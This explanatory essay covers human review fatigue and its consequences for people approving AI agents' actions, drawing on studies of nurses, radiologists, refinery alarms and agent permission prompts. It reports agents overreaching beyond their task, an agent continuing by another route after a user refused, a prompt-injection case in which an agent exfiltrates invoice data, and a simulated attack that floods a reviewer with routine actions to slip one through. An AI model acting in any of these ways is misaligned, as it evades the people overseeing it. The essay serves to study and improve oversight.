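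### Two studies of nurses on the telephone

Julia Allan and colleagues studied nurses on Scotland's medical helpline in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019). A nurse who is unsure about a caller can refer them to see someone the same day, which is safe but expensive. The odds of a nurse making this cautious decision rose by 5.5% with each call she took after a break. The odds rose by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. A nurse who referred half of her callers just after a break would refer about 60% just before the next one.

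Andersson and colleagues ran a stricter test on a similar Swedish service. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they could see the new data. Nurses there rate the urgency of each call from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings and more often choose the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint.

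The researchers tested this in two ways. The first test compared nurses finishing a morning shift with nurses who had just started. Both groups worked between 13:00 and 17:00, and the system shared incoming calls among them almost at random. The nurses finishing their shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while those who had just started had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The second test compared five calls before a break with five calls after it.

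| | Scotland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | About 4,000 | 231,076, with 2,779 to 9,648 in each main test |
| Nurses | 150 | 174 |
| Decision measured | Same-day referral | Urgency rating, and use of the nurse's usual rating |
| Since the last break | Odds of referral up 5.5% per call | No increase before breaks |
| Since the start of the shift | No significant link | No support for a link |

Andersson and colleagues report that in every test the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under decision fatigue. That ratio makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it depends partly on which effects the researchers counted as possible. Their analysis plan allowed for effects with a typical size of 10 points on a scale that only runs from 0 to 4, and such extreme predictions make no effect look good by comparison. The estimates are more informative. Nurses at the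 end of a shift gave slightly higher ratings (d = 0.05), with a plausible range from about zero to 0.10. This range excludes the effect of 0.20 that the study was designed to detect, but not one of 0.10.

Callers' complaints in the Swedish records changed over the day, which could easily create a false pattern of growing fatigue. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at about 08:00, 19.3% at about 18:00 and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues explain in their supplement that counting a nurse's calls since the start of the shift doesn't separate fatigue from time of day, because later calls in a shift also come later in the day.

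The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since neither found that decisions changed with the total amount of work since the start of a shift. They disagree only about breaks, and the Swedish study tested those less well. Swedish nurses took about 21 calls in a shift with two or three breaks, so many runs between breaks must have been only five to seven calls long. In a run of seven, the last five calls are on average only two calls further from the previous break than the first five. At 5.5% per call, the Scottish result predicts odds about 11% higher before the next break, or a d of roughly 0.06. In a run of five, it predicts no difference, because the first five and last five are the same calls. The Swedish estimate was −0.04, with a range up to 0.02, so it still counts somewhat against the Scottish result, but much less than the number of calls in the study implies.

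Andersson and colleagues also had to infer breaks from gaps of 8 to 40 minutes between calls. Nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork, which would hide any benefit of resting. In the Scottish study, the researchers didn't control when nurses took breaks. If nurses put off a break when many urgent callers were waiting, the calls at the end of a long run would be more urgent, and more referrals would be the right response.

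Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows that Allan herself reviewed the Swedish study and judged its conclusions justified. She accepted that the mix of calls could explain changes over the day, but asked whether it could also explain results where the cases hardly vary, such as studies of whether staff wash their hands on entering a ward. She also suggested that software guiding the nurses' decisions might leave little room for fatigue to show. The comparable British service also uses such software, so this doesn't easily explain why the two results differ.

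### Five other reasons to miss something

People who review the work of other people or machines make mistakes for several reasons that don't depend on a store of willpower running out. Any of these can raise the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer lets through.

The first reason is declining vigilance. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial once a second and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. A half-hour rest between spells prevented the decline. In a 2021 study of 99 young adults, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found that as a watch went on, people became less willing to report a signal, less able to tell it from the background, and more likely to lose attention altogether. Watching requires few decisions, so a manager who watches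 a quiet screen all morning could get worse at it without having decided anything.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps repeating. Richard Thompson and William Spencer described its main features in 1966, including that the response returns after a pause and that a new stimulus can restore it. Anthony Vance and colleagues tested this with computer security warnings in 2018. Over a five-day week, brain scans and eye tracking showed people paying less and less attention to the warnings, though their attention partially recovered overnight. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. In a separate three-week trial on people's own phones, participants also heeded the warnings less over time.

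Hospital staff have a related problem, alarm fatigue, in which they stop responding to alarms because there are so many. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms in a month in five intensive care units with 77 beds in total. Of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. They didn't measure how nurses responded. A nurse who ignores an alarm may not be habituated to it, since knowing that nine in ten are false gives her a reason to finish what she is doing first. If that is why she waits, reducing false alarms will help for longer than changing the alarm sounds.

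People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Some of these misses were hasty key presses, and Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect disappeared in their task when people could correct their last answer. But professionals who have time to look can still show the effect. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues slipped known cases into radiologists' ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same images in a set where half the cases had cancer.

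Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that warned them of events. When the computer failed to warn of an event, 41% of the students who had it missed the event, compared with 3% of those who had only the instruments. Experience protects people only partly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, even inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and very experienced ones 45%.

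Finally, a reviewer may not have enough time, which can cause mistakes even before they are tired. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson showed in 1988 that people under time pressure first work faster, then look at less of the information, and under severe pressure switch to a simpler way of deciding. In a small 2015 trial, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read body scans at normal speed and at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 10% to 27% at the faster speed.

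Each explanation predicts something different for the manager who approves orders.

| Explanation | When misses should rise | Would a break help? | What else should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | After many decisions | Yes | Fewer or easier decisions |
| Declining vigilance | During a long watch | Yes | Shorter spells |
| Habituation | After many similar requests | Partly | Requests that look different |
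| Rare targets | From the start, if bad orders are rare | No | Practice on planted bad orders |
| Automation bias | From the start, if the agents are usually right | No | Judging before seeing the agents' answer |
| Lack of time | Whenever the queue is too fast | No, if the queue keeps growing | More reviewers or fewer requests |

The table gives predictions, and the experiments support some better than others. Mackworth tested the effect of rests directly, but the radiology studies didn't, so the "no" for rare targets and automation bias is an inference from what causes those errors.

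### If there is no limited store

If self-control doesn't draw on a limited store, some common advice loses its basis. We would have no reason to think that each approval uses up a fixed amount of willpower, so a cap of fifty decisions a day would need evidence from the job in question. The manager also wouldn't save willpower for decisions about the motors by wearing the same clothes every day.

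A reviewer could still get tired. Hagger and Chatzisarantis, who ran the failed replication, say they believe in a real phenomenon similar to cognitive fatigue and doubt only that a few minutes of self-control can produce it. Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on effort feeling more burdensome after hours of work, rather than on a store of willpower running out. They assumed that people then gather less information and rely more on what they already expect. On that view, a tired reviewer could still examine an order properly if enough depended on it. Baumeister found that depleted people do well again when offered a reward, and he concludes that they were saving their energy and hadn't run out. His theory now makes almost the same prediction, so the two are hard to tell apart by results alone, and in practice it may not matter much which is right.

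The evidence that long watches, repeated warnings, rare faults, trusted machines and rushed work each lead to misses doesn't come from the ego-depletion experiments, so those claims remain supported whatever those experiments show. The claim that rest restores a reviewer is supported mainly for long watches, and to some extent for repeated warnings. It is weakest for people who handle one case after another, the situation it is most often applied to, because the two nurse studies disagree about whether rest helps there.

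So if the manager mistakenly approves the order for 11,800 motors as her sixtieth request of the day, its place in the queue doesn't explain the mistake. The company could find out more by planting similar errors at random points in her queue. If she misses them as often at the fifth request as at the sixtieth, a break is unlikely to help. If she misses more as the morning goes on and fewer after lunch, tiredness becomes a more likely cause, but the company would still have to compare busy mornings with quiet ones to know whether making decisions had tired her.

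## How people review the actions of AI agents

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). In the same post, Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97% and took it as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex.

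Neither figure proves this. If 93% of requests are harmless, a reviewer who never makes a mistake approves 93% of all requests. Judging a reviewer requires knowing which requests they approved.

### Misses and false alarms

Two rates measure a reviewer's accuracy. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, the miss rate is calculated from those 10 and the false-alarm rate from the other 990.

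| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Catches all harm but is too strict | 0 | 60 | 0% | 6.1% | 93% |
| Catches half the harm | 5 | 65 | 50% | 6.6% | 93% |
| Refuses only harmless requests | 10 | 70 | 100% | 7.1% | 93% |
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

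Three of these reviewers approve 93% of requests, although one stops every harmful request and another stops none. When harmful requests are this rare, the approval rate is almost useless for measuring how many a reviewer misses. If a reviewer with no false alarms went from catching every harmful request to catching none, her approval rate would rise by one percentage point.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests, and suggests that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and a user can reject a safe plan because she wanted a different design.

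The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that users let the agent take without asking them first. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how often people miss harmful requests, researchers need requests they know to be harmful. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 people for what they were told was a coding study. The participants worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved.

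Only 143 people (13.6%) refused the command, a miss rate of 86.4%. This miss rate is much stronger evidence of poor review than a high approval rate. The testers also did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each person saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing where in the session the command appeared. If some testers reached 50 prompts because they clicked faster than the rest, they might have missed the command at the fifth prompt too. Fatigue also couldn't explain most of the misses, because testers already missed about 83% of the commands near the start of a session, before they had seen many prompts.

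The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't affect them. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the chart caption reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog calls them developers. The difference matters if some of them couldn't recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for them. It also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the test to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

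### Approving more than the user asked for

An agent can also do damage by going beyond its task in an attempt to help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studies how often people approve such actions. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's goals required and seven that were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

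Each participant used one of three permission systems. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

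| | Person decides every action | Model screens first | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach requests that people saw | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Share of those that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

When people decided on every action, they approved 40.3% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the actions the task required. If overreach counts as harm, these are their miss rate and false-alarm rate. But some of the overreach was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed and many people would welcome. Without that action, the miss rate falls to 32.4%. Participants did distinguish between requests, as only seven let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling.

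People made all 18 decisions in 142 seconds on average, about eight seconds each. That total is too short to tell us much about fatigue, but people still approved a third of the more serious overreach.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set in advance, which left them to make those decisions later. "Never" rules should have helped more, because they apply however tired the participant is. Participants then approved two-thirds of the overreach that came up, including in 24 of the 56 decisions where they had said before the task that the assistant should never take that action.

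Yan warns against concluding that writing rules made people more lenient. For example, people who chose "never" for private information didn't see requests to read their messages, so those who did see them were more open to such requests. The 66.8% is therefore not directly comparable with the 40.3%. This selection can't explain the last row of the table, which includes actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically. After statistical adjustment, the system with rules still blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the system in which people decided every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the system with a model, but that difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

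The systems differed in when people decided, how much each decision covered and what people saw beforehand, so the experiment can't show which of these caused even the reliable difference. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the system with rules, so not everyone was assigned at random. Among the participants recruited before this, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three systems, so asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't reveal how much they let through.

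### Prompts that people skip or can't read

Public reports of damage show other ways that review fails. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files, and problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, and six reports involved both problems.

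An approval prompt can be uninformative because it is too complicated. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a small program that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, changed the word and searched the file for the result. A short prompt can also be uninformative. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains.

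These reports don't give a miss rate, because people had no reason to report the harmful requests they refused or the harmless ones they approved. They also don't show people's motives. Zhong and colleagues connect automatic approval to decision fatigue, but a user may also switch the prompts off before the first one appears, to save time.

Developers themselves give several reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

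| What practitioners said | Share |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring as similar requests kept coming. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and did not read any of it. A third said clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

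The survey is better evidence of why people approve agents' actions carelessly than of how many do. Respondents may not notice or want to admit their own habits, so the true share who have become less careful could be higher than a third. Respondents also came through professional contacts and online forums, where people with strong views about agents may have been more likely to answer.

### Approval and experience

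Developers who are new to Claude Code approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to a report by the technology news site The Decoder on a study by Anthropic. Experienced users may have grown careless, but they may also have learned which tasks are safe to delegate.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 400 people over time as they reviewed code written by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study used 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025. Each review was of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment.

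Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Yu and colleagues considered three explanations: the reviewers had learned to trust the agents for good reason, a growing workload had pushed them towards approval, or they had stopped looking closely out of habit. They favour habit, because reviewers who had only gained trust would presumably still inspect the code as thoroughly and leave as many comments.

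This argument is weak because reviewers comment largely to point out problems. If agents wrote better code, attentive reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. Better code could also explain another of Yu and colleagues' findings, that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

The other checks by Yu and colleagues are more useful. Approval was more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the date. If the agents had improved, approval should have risen for every reviewer at about the same time. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. But more experienced reviewers may also have started giving the agents more suitable tasks. The study had no direct measure of the code's quality, and Yu and colleagues accept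 that the extra approvals would be reasonable if the code did improve.

The time until a request was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one. This includes the time the request spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

### Four reasons for careless approval

A person may approve a harmful request because she has too many to review, because the request doesn't show its consequences, because she has a deadline, or because she has come to trust the agent. These reasons call for different remedies. For example, reducing the number of requests won't help someone who can't tell what a command does.

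Trust can be reasonable even when it leads to a mistake. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and repairing the damage costs $200. Approving without reading then costs an average of 20 cents per request, which is cheaper than spending 30 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, or 50 cents, on a review. If the harmful request instead destroyed a database worth $50,000, approving without reading would cost an average of $50 per request. An agent's good record therefore justifies less checking only where its mistakes would cost little. People do seem to take this into account, since most practitioners in the survey said they check deletions and other risky requests more carefully.

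To separate the reasons, an experiment has to vary one of them and keep the requests the same. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did this by comparing four kinds of prompt that showed different information about the same requests.

| Reason | What an experiment would vary | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | How many requests come before the harmful one | Anthropic's test, with different people early and late |
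| Hidden consequences | What the prompt shows | Hossain and colleagues' experiment |
| Pressure to deliver | The deadline | Interviews and survey answers |
| Justified trust | The agent's record of mistakes | Reviews on GitHub, with no measure of code quality |

None of these studies measures how one reviewer's miss rate changes over time. Yu and colleagues followed the same reviewers for months but didn't know which of the approved changes were faulty. Anthropic knew which command was dangerous but tested each person once. Each participant in Yan's experiment faced several harmful requests, but all within a few minutes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calculates how a tiring reviewer would affect safety, but its results come from modelling, not from a study of people.

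An organisation could look in its own records for indirect signs that reviewers are paying less attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as many requests, whether they take no longer over complicated actions than simple ones, and whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. These patterns could also appear when a reviewer gets faster with practice or the agent improves.

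Measuring a reviewer's miss rate from real mistakes alone would take too long. If the purchasing manager at the pump company handles sixty requests a day and 1% are harmful, she sees about three harmful ones in a five-day week, and the company may never hear about those she misses. Running the planted-error test described earlier for several months would give the company a miss rate for each month. The company would also have to count the good orders she refuses, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

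### Prompts that show consequences

Hossain and colleagues start with an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a prompt that shows only the next action gives the user no reason to refuse.

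The prompt shows the user's original instruction above the exact action, with one sentence describing the action's effect. In this case, the effect is that the auditor would receive an attachment containing material from the raw invoices. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction. She can check the sentence by opening the recorded events it is based on.

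They tested this on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people using each kind of prompt. Everyone decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
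| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, rather than from how the prompt arranged it. The log and the consequence prompt contained the same facts. The adjusted rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence prompt, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the arrangement may have made no difference to harmful approvals. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence prompt than with the log. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

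The full set of facts also made people refuse more harmless requests and take longer to decide. If 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful, the rates in the table give the following results.

| | Short description | Consequence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 83 | 140 |
| Review time, at the median | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

The better prompt would stop about three more harmful requests, but it would also cause 57 more unnecessary refusals and add almost five hours of work. That is worthwhile if a single mistake could expose a company's accounts, but not if the user could undo it in a minute. The benefit could also be smaller in practice. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, and the studies of radiologists show that people miss more when what they are looking for is rare. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, so nobody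 knows whether the sentence about consequences would still hold their attention after a few hundred.

The consequence prompt didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with the log and seven of 30 with the prompt. A one-sentence prompt may be too short to explain such a chain.

This kind of prompt also depends on software working out the consequence correctly. In the user study, every statement of the consequence was correct. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately, and it recognised 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). When the records of the agent's activity were incomplete, it recognised only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the records were complete. A reviewer who trusts a wrong statement would show the automation bias that the prompt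 is meant to prevent. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that an approval request should show whether the user can undo the action and how. They also want people to be able to refuse an entire approach. One practitioner they interviewed turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. If the button refused only the single command, Codex might even have been following its instructions when it tried another route.

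At the pump company, the manager receives the request for 11,800 motors with the line "Stock below forecast demand", which gives the agent's reason but not the effect of the order. A better line would be "Buys almost ten months' supply; forecast is ten times last month's sales." Ordinary code could calculate both numbers from the company's sales records, without relying on anything the agents wrote. If she read that line, she could see the mistake without opening the sales report.

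## How cascades and human review affect each other

A better prompt can help the purchasing manager judge one order, but a cascade may send her dozens of orders and warnings at once. If she then misses more mistakes, her approvals can keep the cascade going. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more activity than people can properly review. They warn that a system can be in this state long before a harmful action gets through, so people may not notice it.

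### A loop with three links

The proposed loop works as follows.

1. A fault spreads, and the parts it reaches send the reviewer requests or alerts.
2. With more to review, she is less likely to catch each fault.
3. The faults she misses cause further errors, which bring more requests and alerts.

No experiment or incident in the earlier sections covers all three links in one agent system, so the evidence for each link comes from a different source.

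The best evidence for the first link comes from industrial plants, where a single disturbance has set off hundreds of alarms. Agent systems probably behave the same way if software monitors many of their parts, but some cascades produce few or no alerts. The extra zero in the pump forecast leads to only one approval request, for motors, and there would be none without a spending limit.

Some evidence for the second link comes from Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, though that result compares different people. More direct evidence about time comes from radiologists, who missed more when they had to read scans at double speed. Reid and colleagues attribute saturation partly to decision fatigue, which is disputed. The link doesn't depend on it, because a reviewer with half as long for each request has less chance to open the sales report even when she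 isn't tired.

Experiments support the third link by showing that a planted error spread widely once it got past the checks. A careless approval might even help an error spread, because Xie and colleagues found that agents passed on a false claim far more often when its wording presented it as approved. They didn't test whether a real person's approval has the same effect. OpenAI let a run continue after an alert in June 2026, which also fits the third link, but nothing shows that the on-call staff were overloaded.

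*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a slower loop that runs through training. Developers often train models on signals from users, including approval. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries without checking them, training could favour summaries that are easy to skim, and later reviewers would then check even less. The paper calls this loop "potential" and supports it with studies in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. It reports no case of the loop occurring in an agent's training.

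### The alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Flammable liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarises its findings in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The causes included poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators' screens gave them no overview of the process, and the large number of alarms made their response less effective.

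HSE's investigators counted 275 alarms in roughly the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. A person who spent ten seconds on each alarm could have dealt with only 66 of them.

The alarms were counted, but their effect on the operators is the investigators' judgement. Nobody can rerun that day with fewer alarms, and the false valve reading might have misled the operators anyway. The case is therefore strong evidence that a cascade can set off many alarms, but weaker evidence that the alarms affected the operators.

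HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where operators were overloaded with alarms even during ordinary work. Explosions at the plant in September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. The control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, or about 12 a minute. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored the alarms. Operators who learn during ordinary work that most alarms don't matter are badly prepared to respond to an important one.

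### How control rooms limit alarms

Process industries now set targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of an established industry guide, opens its chapter on design principles with human-centred design and the operator's role. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines figures from the guide's third edition with figures from international standards.

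| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after a long period, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The first target is based on the time an operator needs to deal with one alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre puts this at about ten minutes, which covers assessing the situation, correcting it and seeing the plant recover. A flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Even ten may be too many, since according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can manage that rate only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. At Milford Haven, about 250 alarms arrived in ten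 minutes.

To meet the targets, engineers review each alarm and record why it exists. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have enough time to carry it out. Engineers often start with alarms that repeat needlessly, because fixing a few of them can remove much of the load. They also give each alarm a priority, aiming for about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. An operator can hide a nuisance alarm, but only for a limited time.

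Some of these methods would work for agents. A company could merge repeated requests, remove prompts that give the reviewer no real choice, and make permission rules expire at the end of the day.

The alarm benchmarks are harder to transfer to agents. The manager's sixty requests in an eight-hour day come to one every eight minutes, which is close to the alarm target, but approving an order is a different job from correcting a fault in a refinery. The IChemE Safety Centre says its benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms and that other industries should adjust them. An agent can also wait for an answer, whereas a chemical process keeps running while the operator reads the alarm.

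### When more escalation catches less

A reviewer who is sent more actions sees a larger share of the harmful ones, but she may catch a smaller share. In the following invented example, agents propose 500 actions a day and software picks the riskiest ones for review.

| Actions escalated | Harmful actions she sees | Share of those she catches | Total caught | Time for each, in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
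| 20 | 60% | 90% | 54% | 24 minutes |
| 50 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 9.6 minutes |
| 100 | 90% | 60% | 54% | 4.8 minutes |
| 500 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 58 seconds |

The total is the second column multiplied by the third. When she gets 100 requests instead of 50, she sees another tenth of the harmful actions but catches only 60% of all those she sees, down from 80%, so the total falls.

The best number of actions to escalate depends on how quickly the reviewer's accuracy drops as requests increase. If she caught 80% of harmful actions at any load, escalating all 500 actions would be best. Because her accuracy drops, she would have to catch more than 64% of the harmful actions among 500 requests to do better than she does with 50.

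The software also has to be good at picking risky actions. If it picked 50 at random, she would see only 10% of the harmful ones and catch 8% of the total. Escalating everything would then be better, even though she would catch only 15%. A company that cuts the number of requests without a reliable way to choose them may therefore become less safe.

The share of wrong actions that reviewers catch can also determine whether a cascade dies out. Suppose each wrong action would cause 1.5 more without review. Catching 64% lowers the reproduction number to 0.54, so the cascade dies out. Catching 15% lowers it only to about 1.3, so errors keep multiplying and filling the review queue.

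*Oversight Has a Capacity* puts this trade-off into a simulation, using 125 actions by coding agents that its author had labelled by hand. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches a set number of reviews, her capacity C. At review number ℓ, her chance of catching a harmful action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Each review beyond the reviewer's capacity lowers her chance of catching a harmful action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, her chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

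| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Harm that gets through at that share | Harm that gets through with everything escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Full escalation does worse in the simulation because of the assumed fatigue curve, so the result can't confirm that real reviewers tire this way. The simulation does show how the best policy depends on the reviewer's capacity, which a company could try to measure.

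The safest share of actions to send to the reviewer was 64% to 72% because 83 of the 125 actions in the test set counted as dangerous. The best share would probably be much lower in a system where 1% of actions are harmful, so these figures aren't a guide for companies.

An attacker can also overload the reviewer on purpose. In the same simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and software that escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action had a 40% chance of approval once there were 50 routine ones. When the software escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100. A cascade could have the same effect by accident if it filled the queue just before an important request.

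### One forecast and 124 items

Suppose the pump company buys 30 other parts through the same agents, one of each per pump, and all are expensive enough that large orders need the manager's approval. On Monday the forecasting agent writes 12,000 instead of 1,200, and the manager receives 31 oversized orders. If the software adds three alerts to each order, about storage space, cash and delivery dates, she has 31 × 4 = 124 items to review on top of her usual sixty.

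The 184 items would take her more than 12 hours at four minutes each. If the extra items all arrive within an hour, she gets about 20 every ten minutes, twice the rate that counts as a flood in a control room. She speeds up and approves some of the orders. If she later cancels those orders by phone and nobody corrects the stock table, the next round of alerts will be about shortages.

All 124 items have the same cause, but the queue doesn't show it. Software that recorded which forecast each order relied on could replace them with a single request: "Forecast rose from 1,200 to 12,000 pumps. 31 orders depend on it." This would give her the kind of overview the refinery's operators lacked. She would make one decision, about the forecast, and have far more time to check it.

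### Sorting, plans, limits and planted errors

Reid and colleagues recommend sorting requests by risk. Software would decide on low-risk, reversible actions, and people would still review those that are hard to undo, have a large impact, affect outsiders or are new to the system. The pump company already does a simple version of this with its $10,000 limit, but price alone is a poor measure of risk. At 50 cents each, 11,800 seals would cost $5,900, so the ordering agent would buy them without human approval. It could also split the $472,000 motor order into 48 smaller ones, each under the limit. A limit on each day's total spending would prevent the splitting, and a check against last month's sales would catch the seal order.

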